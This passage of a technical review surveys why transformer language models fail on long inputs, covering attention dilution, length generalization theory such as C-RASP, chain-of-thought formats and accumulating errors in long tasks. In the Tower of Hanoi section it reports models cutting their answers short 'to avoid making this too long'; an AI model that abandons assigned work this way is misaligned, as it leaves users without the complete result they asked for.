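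No method was best on every task. SSMax outperformed ASEntmax at copying strings 64 times longer than those in training (95.8% against 86.6%). On sorting, every method scored zero at eight times the training length, so dilution can't be the only obstacle there. Each network also used its method from the start of training, so the comparison includes differences in what the networks learned.

Post-normalization rescales the output of attention without changing the attention weights. In *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention*, Zsámboki, Levi and colleagues (2026) studied a task in which a network has to list the tokens missing from its input. Averaging is the right method because every token in the input rules out one answer. But averaging over n tokens shrinks each token's contribution to 1/n, which also shrinks the gap between permitted and forbidden answers. Rescaling the attention output vector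 to a standard length restores the gap.

Zsámboki and colleagues also repeated the maximum-finding experiment with 100 networks trained with different settings. Post-normalization gave higher accuracy more consistently, and its advantage grew with the size of the set. Because it enlarges the irrelevant tokens' contribution as much as the relevant one's, it should help most when the irrelevant values largely cancel out. They may do so in this task because the classes are random.

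### Remedies in long-context models

Some widely used models already adjust attention for length. Chen and colleagues say their analysis justifies the scaling in Qwen models and in YaRN, a method for extending a trained model's context. YaRN's temperature follows a fixed formula, as *TabICLv2* (2026) notes, while SSMax lets each head learn its own constant.

OpenAI's gpt-oss models use a learned sink, an extra term in the softmax denominator that has no value attached. A head can give most of its weight to the sink when no token is relevant. But a sink can't restore the right token's share, because it only makes the denominator larger. When Gollapudi and colleagues added one to their document-finding model, accuracy on HotpotQA with 10,000 documents rose only from 0.5% to 1.0%, whereas SSMax raised it to 56.8%.

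Shortlisting did better still, raising accuracy to 78.5%, almost the same as the search model's. After layer 16, the model kept only the 256 documents with the highest attention scores, as many as a training collection contained. The right document only had to rank in the top 256 of 10,000, and it then had far fewer competitors.

Many sparse attention designs similarly select a limited number of tokens or blocks of text. *DashAttention* (2026) points out that dilution can return during selection. Some designs decide what to keep by combining the softmax weights of several heads, and those weights also flatten as the input gets longer.

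*Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), which examines claims about the Kimi K3 model, distinguishes dilution from the compute needed to compare every pair of tokens. A method that reduces this compute enough to make a million-token context practical does not necessarily keep attention on the right token.

### Does length alone hurt?

Dilution does not seem to be the only problem with long inputs, because a model can answer worse even when it can still find the relevant text. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval* by inserting filler between the information needed for a problem and the question. With inputs of 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B could recite the problem word for word in 970 of 1,000 cases from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but its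 accuracy on the same questions was 24.2% lower than with short inputs.

Reciting a text is easier than using it, because to recite, the model needs to find only one token in each forward pass. To choose an answer, it may have to combine several facts in a single pass, and dilution could still interfere. To test this, Du and colleagues masked the filler so that it received no attention, while the remaining tokens kept their original positions. Accuracy on MMLU still fell by 21.1 percentage points with 30,000 masked tokens, a drop that dilution by the filler can't explain.

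However, masking creates a large gap in position between the facts and the question, and such gaps never occur in training. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (Liu, 2026) compared masked filler with the same filler left visible. The models had to find a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" in a long text. At 32,000 tokens, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 96–99% of questions correctly with neutral visible filler but only 48–54% when the filler was masked. In this task, the gap in position lowered accuracy, while length itself had almost no effect.

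The result is compatible with the dilution lemma. For one token to get half the attention weight among 32,000 equally irrelevant ones, its logit must exceed theirs by about 10.4, and some heads in Gemma 2B had a logit spread larger than that.

In inputs of 8,000 to 32,000 tokens, accuracy fell to 11–21% when Liu replaced the neutral text with statements in the same format as the target. Nearly all of the drop came from statements that gave the river a different code. The title attributes the drop to competition for attention, and attention on the target did predict the errors far better than length did. But more attention capacity could not have settled which code was correct, because nothing in the prompt indicated it. Up to 2,048 tokens, accuracy was 97–100% on inputs with similar statements but no contradiction. Every longer input contained a contradiction, so the effect of merely similar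 statements at those lengths is unknown.

Liu's finding that added length does little harm to accuracy may not extend beyond retrieval. On MMLU, 4,096 tokens of visible neutral filler lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy only from 59.1% to 57.5%, but the same amount of blank space lowered it to 36.0%. Du and colleagues found that models can partly avoid the loss by copying out the relevant information and then solving the problem from the copy alone. With about 26,000 tokens of filler, this raised Mistral-7B's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 35.5% to 66.7%.

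Long inputs can also shorten a model's reasoning. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) placed long passages of Shakespeare before olympiad mathematics problems. The accuracy of gpt-oss-120b fell from 73.8% to 64.0%, and its average chain of thought shrank from 24,180 tokens to 11,876. Qwen3.5-27B showed the same pattern. Some of the lost accuracy may therefore come from the models ending their reasoning too early, even if attention could still find everything in the problem.

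## Learning from short inputs: whether the model has the right program

A network can fail on long inputs because it runs out of some resource, but also because training never gave it the right procedure. Training inputs have a maximum length, and many different rules can fit all of them. Length generalization is correct performance on inputs longer than any seen in training. When it fails, three things could be missing:

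- The architecture may be unable to express the algorithm, which means that no setting of the weights carries out its steps.
- Such weights may exist, but training on short inputs may lead to others.
- The network may have the right weights but too few resources to finish on this input.

Only the last of these, on its own, is capacity-limited execution.

A wrong rule and limited capacity can produce identical errors. Suppose a network learns addition from sums of at most four digits. One rule that fits all of these sums is to work out each carry from the current column and the three to its right, and to assume no carry if each of the four columns adds up to 9. For 99995 + 7, this rule gives 2, the same answer as the limited adder that stopped after two rounds. A third round would fix the limited adder, but more layers would not fix the network, because it has a bug in its rule, which covers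 only four columns however many layers there are.

### From experiments to a programming language

According to *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers* (Izzo, Nichani and Lee, 2025), Anil and colleagues found in 2022 that transformers fail on longer versions of certain reasoning tasks unless the prompt gets them to write out their steps in a suitable way. Transformers could handle longer versions of other tasks, so researchers looked for what distinguished the two kinds of task.

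*What Algorithms can Transformers Learn?* (2023) conjectured that transformers tend to generalize to longer inputs on tasks that have a short program in RASP-L. This language is a restricted version of RASP, a 2021 programming language whose operations mirror those of a transformer. *Looped Transformers for Length Generalization* (2024) lists tasks that fit the conjecture. Transformers generalize to longer inputs on counting, sorting, finding the most common token and copying a string of distinct tokens. They have trouble doing so on addition, parity and general copying, which have no known RASP-L program. Programs that repeat a RASP-L step more times for longer inputs can solve all three, and networks that loop their layers in the same way generalized better.

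*How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) questions whether a short program makes a task easy to learn. A large network starts with random weights that mix many computations chaotically, and training may never isolate the useful one. This concern is reasonable, but it mainly applies to whether a network learns the short inputs at all, and most of the experiments below kept only networks that had already mastered them.

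### A C-RASP program

C-RASP, the counting language that came up in connection with depth, made the conjecture precise. At each position in a text, a program can count how many positions so far meet some condition. It can compare counts, combine the results with "and", "or" and "not", and use them as conditions for further counts. This program checks whether brackets balance:

1. *opens* = the number of "(" so far
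2. *closes* = the number of ")" so far
3. *broken* = *closes* is greater than *opens*
4. *breaks* = the number of positions so far where *broken* is true
5. *balanced* = *opens* equals *closes*, and *breaks* is 0

On the text "())(", it runs as follows.

| | ( | ) | ) | ( |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| opens | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| closes | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| broken | no | no | yes | no |
| breaks | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
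| balanced | no | yes | no | no |

The totals match at the end, but the program has recorded that a bracket closed too early. A transformer can do each count by averaging, as in the bfloat16 example, because comparing two fractions of the same total gives the same result as comparing the counts. The program never refers to the length of the text.

C-RASP has no program for parity or for finding the most recent of several items. In a text made of a's, b's and blanks, for example, a program can count the a's and b's but can't determine which letter came last. An extended version, C-RASP[pos], adds some information about position, such as which token is a fixed number of places back, but that isn't enough because the latest letter may be any number of blanks away.

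### The guarantee and its idealized learner

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* (2024), by Xinting Huang and colleagues, proved that tasks with a C-RASP program do generalize to greater lengths, for an idealized learner that works as follows:

1. It receives the correct answer for every input up to some length n.
2. It considers only transformers of finite precision that treat positions in a uniform way. The effect of one position on another may depend on the distance between them, but not on where they are, and must vanish beyond some distance.
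3. Among those that fit all the data, it picks one that a fixed measure of complexity ranks as simple.

A wrong rule gives a wrong answer on some input, so the learner discards it once the training length n reaches the length of that input. Only finitely many rules are as simple as the correct one, so beyond some training length no wrong rule is left. Real training adjusts weights step by step on a sample of inputs, and the proof does not show that it ends up with the same network.

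The proof also leaves out dilution. In the version that Izzo and colleagues describe, the network multiplies its attention scores by the logarithm of the input length, as SSMax does. A token whose score is 1 below the best then gets 1/n of the best token's weight. If the network rounds values of 2⁻⁸ or less to zero, that token gets no weight once the input has 256 tokens. The guarantee therefore covers whether the learner finds the right program, under the assumption that attention stays sharp enough to run it.

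### Languages inside and outside C-RASP

The broadest test so far uses regular languages, which are those a finite-state machine can check. *Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) gives an efficient procedure for deciding whether such a language has a C-RASP program. The language of strings built from the blocks ab and bbaa has one, but the similar language built from ab and aabb does not. With ab and bbaa, the first letter of a block identifies the block, and running totals are enough to work out the current position. Both ab and aabb start with a, so the network has to track what has happened since the latest block began.

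The researchers trained small networks on 125 languages, using strings of up to 50 letters, and tested them on strings of up to 500. After each letter, the network had to output the state the machine would be in. Accuracy stayed near 100% well beyond the training lengths on languages inside C-RASP, but collapsed on the others, usually soon after length 50. This split persisted with ten times as much training data, and with training strings of up to 200 letters from a set of more complex languages.

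For each language, Yang and colleagues chose the network design that did best on the longest test strings, and their main plots show the best run. The successes therefore show what training can achieve, which may be better than the usual result. The failures are more convincing because they occurred despite this selection. In an earlier study, Li and Cotterell were more pessimistic about some languages inside C-RASP, but they tested only three languages of the kind in dispute and used a different training task.

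Circuit classes predict these results much less well. A shallow circuit can easily find the latest letter among blanks, yet transformers don't reliably do this on longer inputs. Some failures on tasks outside C-RASP may still occur because the network can't express the task. For the transformers in *Knee-Deep in C-RASP*, no weights solve a task outside C-RASP at every length. C-RASP is therefore better for predicting which tasks will fail at greater lengths than for explaining why they fail.

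### What pretraining changes

Large language models have seen far more varied text than these small networks, which might have taught them more general methods. Veitsman, Jobanputra and colleagues tested this in *Born a Transformer* (2025) with retrieval and copying tasks. In the retrieval tasks, a model had to name the token just before or just after a given one. A C-RASP[pos] program exists for this if the given token occurs only once or the question is about its first occurrence, but not if the question is about its last. A program also exists for copying distinct tokens, but not for copying text with repeated tokens.

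They fine-tuned the 1.5-billion-parameter version of GPT-2 on inputs of up to 100 tokens and tested it on inputs of 101 to 200 tokens. On the longer inputs, its accuracy was perfect for every task with a program and dropped for every task without one. They reported only runs that had fully learned the training data.

Without fine-tuning, however, the larger models Qwen2.5-32B and Llama-3 70B copied repeated tokens almost perfectly on inputs of up to 50 tokens but did poorly at finding the first occurrence of a token, which should be easier in theory. They were also better at naming the next token than the previous one, although the two tasks are equally hard in C-RASP[pos]. The researchers traced this difference to induction heads, attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy the token after it. Disabling them ruined forward copying but hardly affected backward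 copying. Disabling the heads that copy the token before the earlier occurrence had the opposite effect. Fine-tuning removed most of the difference between the two directions.

The limits on copying reappeared when the models had to copy longer texts, paragraphs of about 500 tokens of randomized Lorem Ipsum, a meaningless filler text. Almost every error began after a token that was followed by different tokens elsewhere in the paragraph. If "dolor" is followed by "sit" in one place and "amet" in another, matching "dolor" alone can't determine what comes next. A model that relies on this matching has the wrong rule for repeated text, even if it copies most paragraphs nearly perfectly.

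Veitsman and colleagues fine-tuned only this model, which is small by current standards. They point out that larger models train on much longer inputs, so length generalization may matter less for them. A model can copy a paragraph correctly without a general method if its training included enough paragraphs of that length.

### How long the training inputs must be

The original guarantee shows that some training length is enough, but not which one. Izzo and colleagues gave the first bounds for transformers, using the idea that a short input can stand in for a long one. If a network only averages its tokens, for example, a million tokens of which 30% are a's have the same effect as 100 tokens of which 30% are a's. Two such networks that agree on all short inputs must therefore nearly agree on all long ones. For networks with one layer and finite precision, it is enough to train on lengths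 up to a constant times the larger of

2^(p/γ) and L²Δ⁷S⁶τ² / ε²

Here p is the number of bits, γ the smallest gap between the best attention score and a lower one, and L a measure of the size of the weights. The position code repeats after Δ places and tracks exact distances up to τ. S is the number of different tokens, and ε is the permitted error.

Halving the permitted error multiplies the second term by four, and doubling the vocabulary multiplies it by 64. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, S⁶ alone is about 10²⁸, so the formula isn't useful for training real language models. Small experiments supported its general direction, because the error on long inputs leveled off, and it did so at a lower value when the training inputs were longer.

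No computable bound of this kind covers every C-RASP program, according to a proof cited in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026). Useful bounds therefore have to be limited to either small networks or restricted versions of the language.

In *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026) studied how the number of training inputs trades off against their length. Their transformers round every number, including the sums in attention, and have no positional encodings. One can describe such a network as a machine that never returns to a state it has left. Training strings reveal the machine's full behavior only if they are long enough to take it through its longest chain of states.

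Strings that are only just long enough seldom do so. One of Henry and colleagues' tasks is to detect whether a string contains every letter of an alphabet. With 15 letters, about three in a million random strings of length 15 contain them all, compared with about 60% of strings of length 50. A few long strings can therefore be more informative than a huge number of short ones, and the trained networks showed this pattern. They note that their theory predicts how the requirements grow, but does not give realistic numbers for a particular model.

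### Parity with a limit

A task can have a C-RASP program and still fail in practice. Parity has no program, but it gets one if the number of a's has a limit. To accept strings with an even number of a's and at most 2k of them, a program can list the possibilities:

*a's = 0, or a's = 2, or a's = 4, …, or a's = 2k*

The theory therefore predicts length generalization for every k, but experiments had already found failures for values such as k = 50.

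Zetzsche and colleagues attribute the conflict to the length of the program. A program that checks for more than k a's needs only one comparison, and writing k = 1,000 takes ten bits. The parity program needs a separate item for each even number. They proved that any parity program in the two restricted versions of C-RASP they studied must grow at least in proportion to k. They also proved that the number of examples that is enough grows exponentially with the size of the program. That number is polynomial in k for the threshold and exponential in k for parity.

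They trained four-layer networks on both tasks. The training strings had up to 50 letters, or up to 256 for k = 64, and the longest test strings were three times as long.

| k | Parity, accuracy on the longest strings |
|---|---|
| 4 | 93.1% |
| 8 | 84.2% |
| 16 | 82.5% |
| 32 | 85.6% |
| 64 | 74.2% |

On the threshold task, accuracy was at least 93.8% for every k. The difference fits the theory, but an upper bound on the number of examples can't prove that parity needs that many. The row for k = 32 is also not a fair test, because the limit there is 64 a's and a training string of 50 letters can't exceed it.

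The percentages also overstate how well the parity networks did. Most of the long test strings with an odd number of a's also exceed the limit, so for k = 8, a rule that ignored parity and checked only the limit would have scored about 97%. The network's 84% suggests that it had learned something that fitted short strings but applied even the limit incorrectly on long ones.

### Chains of thought that extend to greater lengths

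A chain of thought lets a transformer solve problems outside TC0 in principle. In *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)*, Kraus, Sarrof and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model can learn such chains from short examples. They proved that if the chain uses a fixed set of symbols and a C-RASP[pos] program can choose each next token, the problem is in TC0. For any problem outside TC0, there are infinitely many lengths at which the idealized learner, trained on inputs up to that length, fails on some longer input. Tracking five cups is probably outside TC0.

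A chain with a suitable form can still help with problems inside TC0. For the parity of 1101, Kraus and colleagues have the model write "even, odd, even, odd", alternating until it has written one more word than there are 1s. The last word is the answer. At each step, the model only has to compare two counts and look at the word it has just written. If it instead updated the parity bit by bit, it would also have to find the next bit in the input among many identical ones.

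The researchers identify this search as one of two obstacles. A model that simulates a general computer must find a particular memory cell, but long inputs written with a fixed set of symbols contain many identical stretches. They solve this by giving every cell a unique label, which they call a signpost token, so the model can find the cell by matching its label.

The other obstacle is reading the latest value of a cell that has changed several times. If the chain records only "x = 1, x = 0, x = 1", the model has to find the last entry, which C-RASP can't do. Kraus and colleagues instead record each change with its old and new value, as in "x: 0→1, x: 1→0, x: 0→1". Here x has changed to 1 twice and back to 0 once, so it must now be 1. With more than two possible values, the current one is the value that x has entered once more than it has left. If there is no such value, x is back at its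 starting value. The model can therefore compare counts instead of searching for the last entry.

With an unlimited supply of signposts, these chains can simulate any Turing machine, and the length guarantee applies to them. A chain's length grows only in proportion to the machine's running time plus the length of its input. Real vocabularies are finite, but a model with a fixed context window needs at most half as many signposts as the window has tokens.

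The researchers trained six-layer networks on chains of up to 30 tokens and tested them on up to 60. On parity, the format with value changes generalized to twice the training length, while the ordinary format failed. On rearrangements of five objects, signposts alone worked up to about 1.7 times the training length, and adding value changes improved accuracy further. These results come from the best three runs for each format, which the researchers chose partly by accuracy on longer inputs. Similar changes to prompts helped three existing language models, including Llama-3.3-70B. For example, the models gave a variable's final value more accurately when comments in the code recorded each change.

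Huang, Wen and colleagues (2025) proved in *Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* that a one-layer transformer trained with ordinary gradient descent can learn to track rearrangements of five or more objects with a chain of thought. This seems to contradict the previous result, but the two are compatible because, as Kraus and colleagues point out, the proof also relies on a growing set of symbols that identify the individual steps.

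In Huang and colleagues' setting, the trained network handles chains only a constant factor longer than those in training. It has learned the right step, but irrelevant parts of the input take more of its attention as the chain grows. This is closer to capacity-limited execution than to a wrong program. They also proved that the network can extend its range by training on chains it has written itself, with each round doubling the length it can solve.

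### Position codes and shortcuts

Some failures look like a capacity limit because they begin at a definite length. GPT-2, for example, learns a separate vector for each input position. If no training input is longer than 50 tokens, the vector for position 51 keeps its random starting value. The network may then fail abruptly at the 51st token, although it has enough layers and bits to continue. A 20-token input that starts at position 60 could fail in the same way.

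Researchers can prevent this by starting each training input at a random position. Veitsman and colleagues placed inputs of up to 100 tokens anywhere in the first 200 positions, which trained all 200 vectors without showing the model an input longer than 100 tokens. Kraus and colleagues did the same and also shifted the numbering of their signposts. Codes that depend on the distance between tokens avoid untrained vectors, but a long input can still contain distances that never occurred in training. The masked filler that lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy in the previous section created such distances.

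A shortcut, a learned rule that agrees with the correct algorithm only on inputs like those in training, can also fail at a definite length. Liu and colleagues used the term slightly differently in their 2022 work on "shortcuts to automata", which showed that transformers can imitate many finite-state machines with far fewer layers than the machine takes steps. This kind of shortcut may be correct at every length. For example, combining cup swaps in pairs gives the right answer at any length if the model has enough layers. But Yang and colleagues note that networks in the experiments by Liu and colleagues could learn a language up to a fixed length and still fail on longer strings.

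A network trained to compute the parity of strings of up to 50 bits could count the 1s and then look up the count in a table that lists whether each number from 0 to 50 is even. It would be right on every training string, so an investigator might conclude that it had learned parity. But the table would have no entry for a string of 51 ones, and adding layers or numerical precision would not supply one.

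## Long written-out work: how small errors build up

A model that writes out its work doesn't have to fit a whole procedure into one forward pass. But it can make a mistake at any written step, and later steps use the results of earlier ones. Long calculations can therefore fail even when the model has the right procedure and enough layers for each step.

### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, tested reasoning models on puzzles that they could make larger without changing the rules. In the Tower of Hanoi, the player must move a stack of disks from one of three pegs to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks has 2ⁿ − 1 moves, or 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

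Models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 solved the small puzzles, but their accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks. Around that point they started to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Shojaee and colleagues then put the solution algorithm in the prompt, so that the models only had to carry it out, but accuracy still collapsed at about the same size.

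Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus, attributed the failures to the design of the experiment. Each move in a list takes about ten tokens, so a limit of 64,000 tokens leaves room for only 12 or 13 disks, and some models stopped early, writing that this was "to avoid making this too long". The larger versions of another puzzle, River Crossing, had no solution. Lawsen also asked several models for a program that prints the moves for 15 disks, and nearly all of the programs were correct, though there were few trials.

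The programs are good evidence that the models had the right procedure, but they don't show that the models could carry it out by writing each move. The token limit explains little, because most models failed before nine disks, as Lawsen concedes in the reply. In a revised version of their paper, Shojaee and colleagues report that with eight disks the first wrong move came at around move 40 of 255. They also dropped the unsolvable puzzles and noted that the models had already failed at River Crossing puzzles with 11 moves.

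In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025) removed the need for long outputs by asking Gemini 2.5 Pro for a few moves at a time, with each prompt starting from the position the model had reached. The model still began to fail the Towers of Hanoi at around eight disks. Yet it reliably solved River Crossing with 100 pairs of people and a boat for four, which can take 200 moves. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where few sequences of moves are valid.

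The number of moves is therefore a poor guide to where a model will fail. Shojaee and colleagues also found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet made more than 100 correct moves with ten disks but fewer than 50 with 12. The shortest solution for 12 disks begins with the entire ten-disk solution, so if the model was following the standard method, it went wrong on moves it could make correctly in the smaller puzzle.

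### If every step carried the same risk

The simplest account of long tasks assumes that each step succeeds with the same probability p, independently of the others, and that the model never corrects a mistake. The chance of completing H steps is then pᴴ. Setting this equal to a chosen success rate s gives the horizon, the longest task that the model completes at that rate:

H = ln s / ln p

| Accuracy per step | Steps at a 50% success rate | Steps at an 80% success rate |
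|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 22 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 223 |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 2,231 |

Cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the horizon about ten times longer, so a small gain on short tests can mean a large gain on long tasks.

A constant error rate can also look like a sudden collapse. Each extra disk in the Tower of Hanoi roughly doubles the number of moves, which roughly squares the chance of success. At 99% accuracy per move, a model would solve 73% of puzzles with five disks, 53% with six, 28% with seven, 8% with eight and 0.6% with nine. Its accuracy per move is the same at eight disks as at five, and the errors could all be slips.

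However, under this assumption the first error should come equally early with 10 disks and with 12, but for Claude 3.7 Sonnet it did not. The formula is useful mainly as a baseline, because departures from it show that the error rate changes during the task or depends on the problem.

### Keeping a running total

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun et al., 2025) uses a task that requires no planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. In each turn, the model receives one word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the correct totals are 88 and then 57.

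They tested the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, and told the models to answer without written reasoning. All but the two smallest models were almost always right on the first turn. But even the best one, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without an error. At a constant error rate, that would take at least 4.5% errors per turn, far more than on the first turn. (Answers in the wrong format also counted as errors, and in most models these affected about a tenth of the samples.)

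The models stayed almost perfect over many turns when they only had to look up words or only had to add two new numbers. Accuracy declined slowly when they received the numbers directly and kept a running total, and much faster when they had to look up the words and keep the total.

Sinha and colleagues also measured the accuracy of each turn separately by checking whether the model had updated its previous total correctly, so a mistake carried forward from an earlier turn didn't count against it. Accuracy still fell in later turns. The growing context might have been harder to use, or the model's earlier mistakes might have made new ones more likely, an effect the researchers call self-conditioning.

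To separate the effect of length from self-conditioning, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones, a chosen share of which were wrong, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even with an entirely correct history, accuracy was lower than on the first turn, so length alone reduced it. Accuracy fell further as the share of wrong answers rose. In models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, the effect of length almost disappeared over 100 turns, but self-conditioning remained.

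In this experiment, the correct and incorrect histories have practically the same length, and the network reads them with the same layers and the same number of bits. Running out of depth, precision or room therefore can't explain the difference in results. A constant rate of slips can't explain it either. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the models have been trained to continue a text in the most likely way, and a text full of wrong totals is likely to continue with another wrong total.

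Several remedies helped only partly:

- Showing the model only its most recent turns improved accuracy considerably, but this works only if the task doesn't depend on anything older.
- Telling the model to check its earlier total helped Gemma3 at first, until the longer answers filled its context. The Qwen3 models sometimes made arithmetic mistakes in the check itself.
- Taking a majority vote over many samples brought only a small gain. If the errors had been independent slips, voting should have removed most of them.

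Written reasoning had a much larger effect. Qwen3 models trained to reason before answering were as accurate at turn 100 with an entirely wrong history as with a correct one. Their reasoning did not refer back to their earlier answers. They may have added up all the numbers from the start, which avoids old mistakes but is a different procedure from updating the last total. The training also matters. Gemma3 models that were only told to think step by step were still influenced by their earlier mistakes.

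Sinha and colleagues also tested how many words models could add up at once with at least 80% accuracy. Without written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could add no more than six. Among models that reasoned in writing, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Grok 4 reached 384, Claude 4 Sonnet reached 432 and GPT-5 reached 2,176. By the horizon formula, GPT-5's result corresponds to about one error in 10,000 steps. These models date from 2025, and the leading models of late 2026 can probably go much further.

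The same pattern may occur in practical work. Sinha and colleagues read annotated failures of AI agents and judged that something like self-conditioning played a part in 20% of the failures on GAIA (a set of questions for AI assistants), 33% on a simulated shopping site and 48% on simulated household tasks. These estimates are rough because it is often unclear which step in such a task was wrong.

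### Which part of the work fails

Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, scored several parts of one long task separately. Qwen3-8B processed 400 records, one per message, without written reasoning. For each record, it had to write how many records it had seen so far, copy a code in capital letters and add two numbers. If the code had appeared before, the model had to report a duplicate instead.

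In 20 runs with different records, the model never got the count wrong. Errors in copying and adding stayed below 0.5% per step, with at most a modest rise. But the rate of first errors in spotting duplicates rose from 0.19% per step in the first half to 1.1% in the second.

Part of this rise came from harder questions. The model was no worse late in the task at recognizing codes from 5 or 40 records earlier, but it missed 20 of 80 codes from 150 records earlier, a distance that could only occur later in the task. It also reported new codes as duplicates once before step 200 and 39 times after it, when it had many more codes to compare. A capacity limit would make errors more common as the amount of stored information grows, but Serval's design can't separate that amount from elapsed time or context length.

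Serval inserted a block of irrelevant text before each record, which made the prompt only about 14% longer at step 100. The model now lost count in all 20 runs, while copying and adding showed no clear change. A shorter block listing the codes already seen disrupted the count even more, so length was not the main cause.

In another experiment, Serval changed one of the model's earlier counts so that it was ten too high. The model carried the extra ten forward in all 20 runs. It could do this without making a new mistake, by correctly adding one to the wrong count. In self-conditioning, by contrast, the updates themselves get worse. When Serval put the true count before every message, the model returned to the correct count within two steps.

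### A formula for accumulating errors

Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that small inaccuracies in attention add up over a long task until they push the model to a wrong token. They make four assumptions:

1. On a given task, the model behaves like a small transformer whose weights differ slightly from those of an ideal one that is always right.
2. This difference shifts the final vector. The model writes a wrong token exactly when the shift is longer than some threshold τ.
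3. The largest shift during an answer has q components, which correspond roughly to the plausible wrong tokens. Across different inputs, each component follows a bell curve with mean zero and variance v.
4. The variance grows with the length of the task, c, as v = σ²c²ᵅ, where σ is a constant.

If the inaccuracies from different tokens are independent, the variance grows in proportion to c, so α is ½. If they all push in the same direction, the variance grows as c², so α is 1. Raju and Netrapalli use α = 1.

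The answer is right if the largest shift stays below τ. With r = qσ²/τ², which measures the noise, the accuracy is

a = γ(q/2, q/(2rc²)) / Γ(q/2)

Here Γ is the gamma function, an integral that extends factorials to fractions, and γ is the incomplete gamma function, which stops that integral at its second argument. Only r and q remain to be fitted. For q = 2, the formula simplifies to a = 1 − exp(−1/(rc²)).

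The curve stays near 100% for short tasks and then falls quickly. For Gemini 2.5 Flash on the Tower of Hanoi, the fitted values are r = 0.000261 and q = 3.2. They give a 50% success rate at about 69 moves, the same as a constant error rate of 1%, but the two curves have different shapes:

| Moves | Constant 1% error rate | Fitted curve for Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| 35 | 70% | 98% |
| 69 | 50% | 50% |
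| 138 | 25% | 9% |

For very long tasks, the accuracy falls as a power of c. When y is small, γ(x, y) is close to yˣ/x. In the general formula, y shrinks as c⁻²ᵅ and x is q/2, so the accuracy shrinks as c^(−αq). Raju and Netrapalli's appendix gives this result, but their main text mistakenly doubles the exponent to −2αq. With α = 1 and q = 2, doubling the length of a very long task divides the accuracy by 4, whereas the main text's exponent would imply dividing it by 16.

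### Eight tasks and one failure

Raju and Netrapalli tested the formula with about 200,000 different prompts on Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, all with written reasoning. The tasks were:

- reversing a list
- repeatedly multiplying a number by one value and adding another
- choosing the entries of a list with the largest sum, without taking two neighbors
- the Tower of Hanoi
- ordinary addition
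- addition with a prescribed algorithm
- binary addition
- multiplying a long number by 7,869

For the Tower of Hanoi, Raju and Netrapalli always used ten disks and varied how many moves the model had to write. They labeled the disks randomly so that a memorized solution would not help, and supplied a rule for working out each move from the binary form of the move's number. Accuracy still collapsed as the number of moves grew, with the fitted curves falling to 50% at about 37 moves for DeepSeek-R1, 69 for Flash and 130 for Pro. Because the models had an explicit rule, Raju and Netrapalli attribute the collapse to accumulating errors rather than a failure of reasoning.

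The formula fitted nearly every combination of task and model well, but it failed completely for Gemini Pro on ordinary addition, where accuracy varied erratically with length. Raju and Netrapalli suspected that the model used different algorithms for numbers of different lengths, which would violate the first assumption. They wrote a prompt that avoided the word "addition" and told the model to split both numbers into digits, reverse the lists, add the pairs and carry from left to right. With this prompt, the results followed the formula.

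This supports their explanation, although they did not observe which algorithms the model had used before. The new fit is also hard to interpret, because q counts the directions an error can take and the fit gives q = 0.56.

They also tried to make attention easier by prompting Flash to turn each number into a polynomial, so that 34 becomes 3x + 4, then multiply the polynomials and convert the result back. This gave each digit a label for its place, much like the signpost tokens that Kraus and colleagues used. In the fitted curves, the success rate falls to 50% at about 8 digits for Flash and 12 for Pro with the ordinary prompt, and at about 17 for Flash with the labels.

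This gain may come from a better way to find the right digit, but the new prompt also changed the order of the calculation and told the model to check two error-prone steps. A cleaner test would label the digits and change nothing else.

The good fits do not show that attention causes the errors. Raju and Netrapalli did not measure attention in these models, and α = ½ and α = 1 fit their data equally well. They chose α = 1 because it gives smaller values of q, which are easier to interpret. Other kinds of error that grow with length could produce a similar curve.

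Unlike an account based on slips, their theory implies that a problem that fails once should fail every time, a difference the accuracy curve doesn't reveal. The bell curves describe how the shift varies between inputs, and the theory treats the shift as fixed for any one input. But reasoning models usually write a different chain of thought on each run, and the data can't show whether failures recur because every prompt in the experiment was different.

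### Running the same problem again

Suppose a model averages 50% accuracy on 200 problems of the same length, with 20 runs per problem. If its errors are random slips, it has about a 50% chance of solving each problem on each run, so it should solve nearly all the problems between 5 and 15 times. If the errors are systematic, it should solve about half the problems in all 20 runs and the other half in none.

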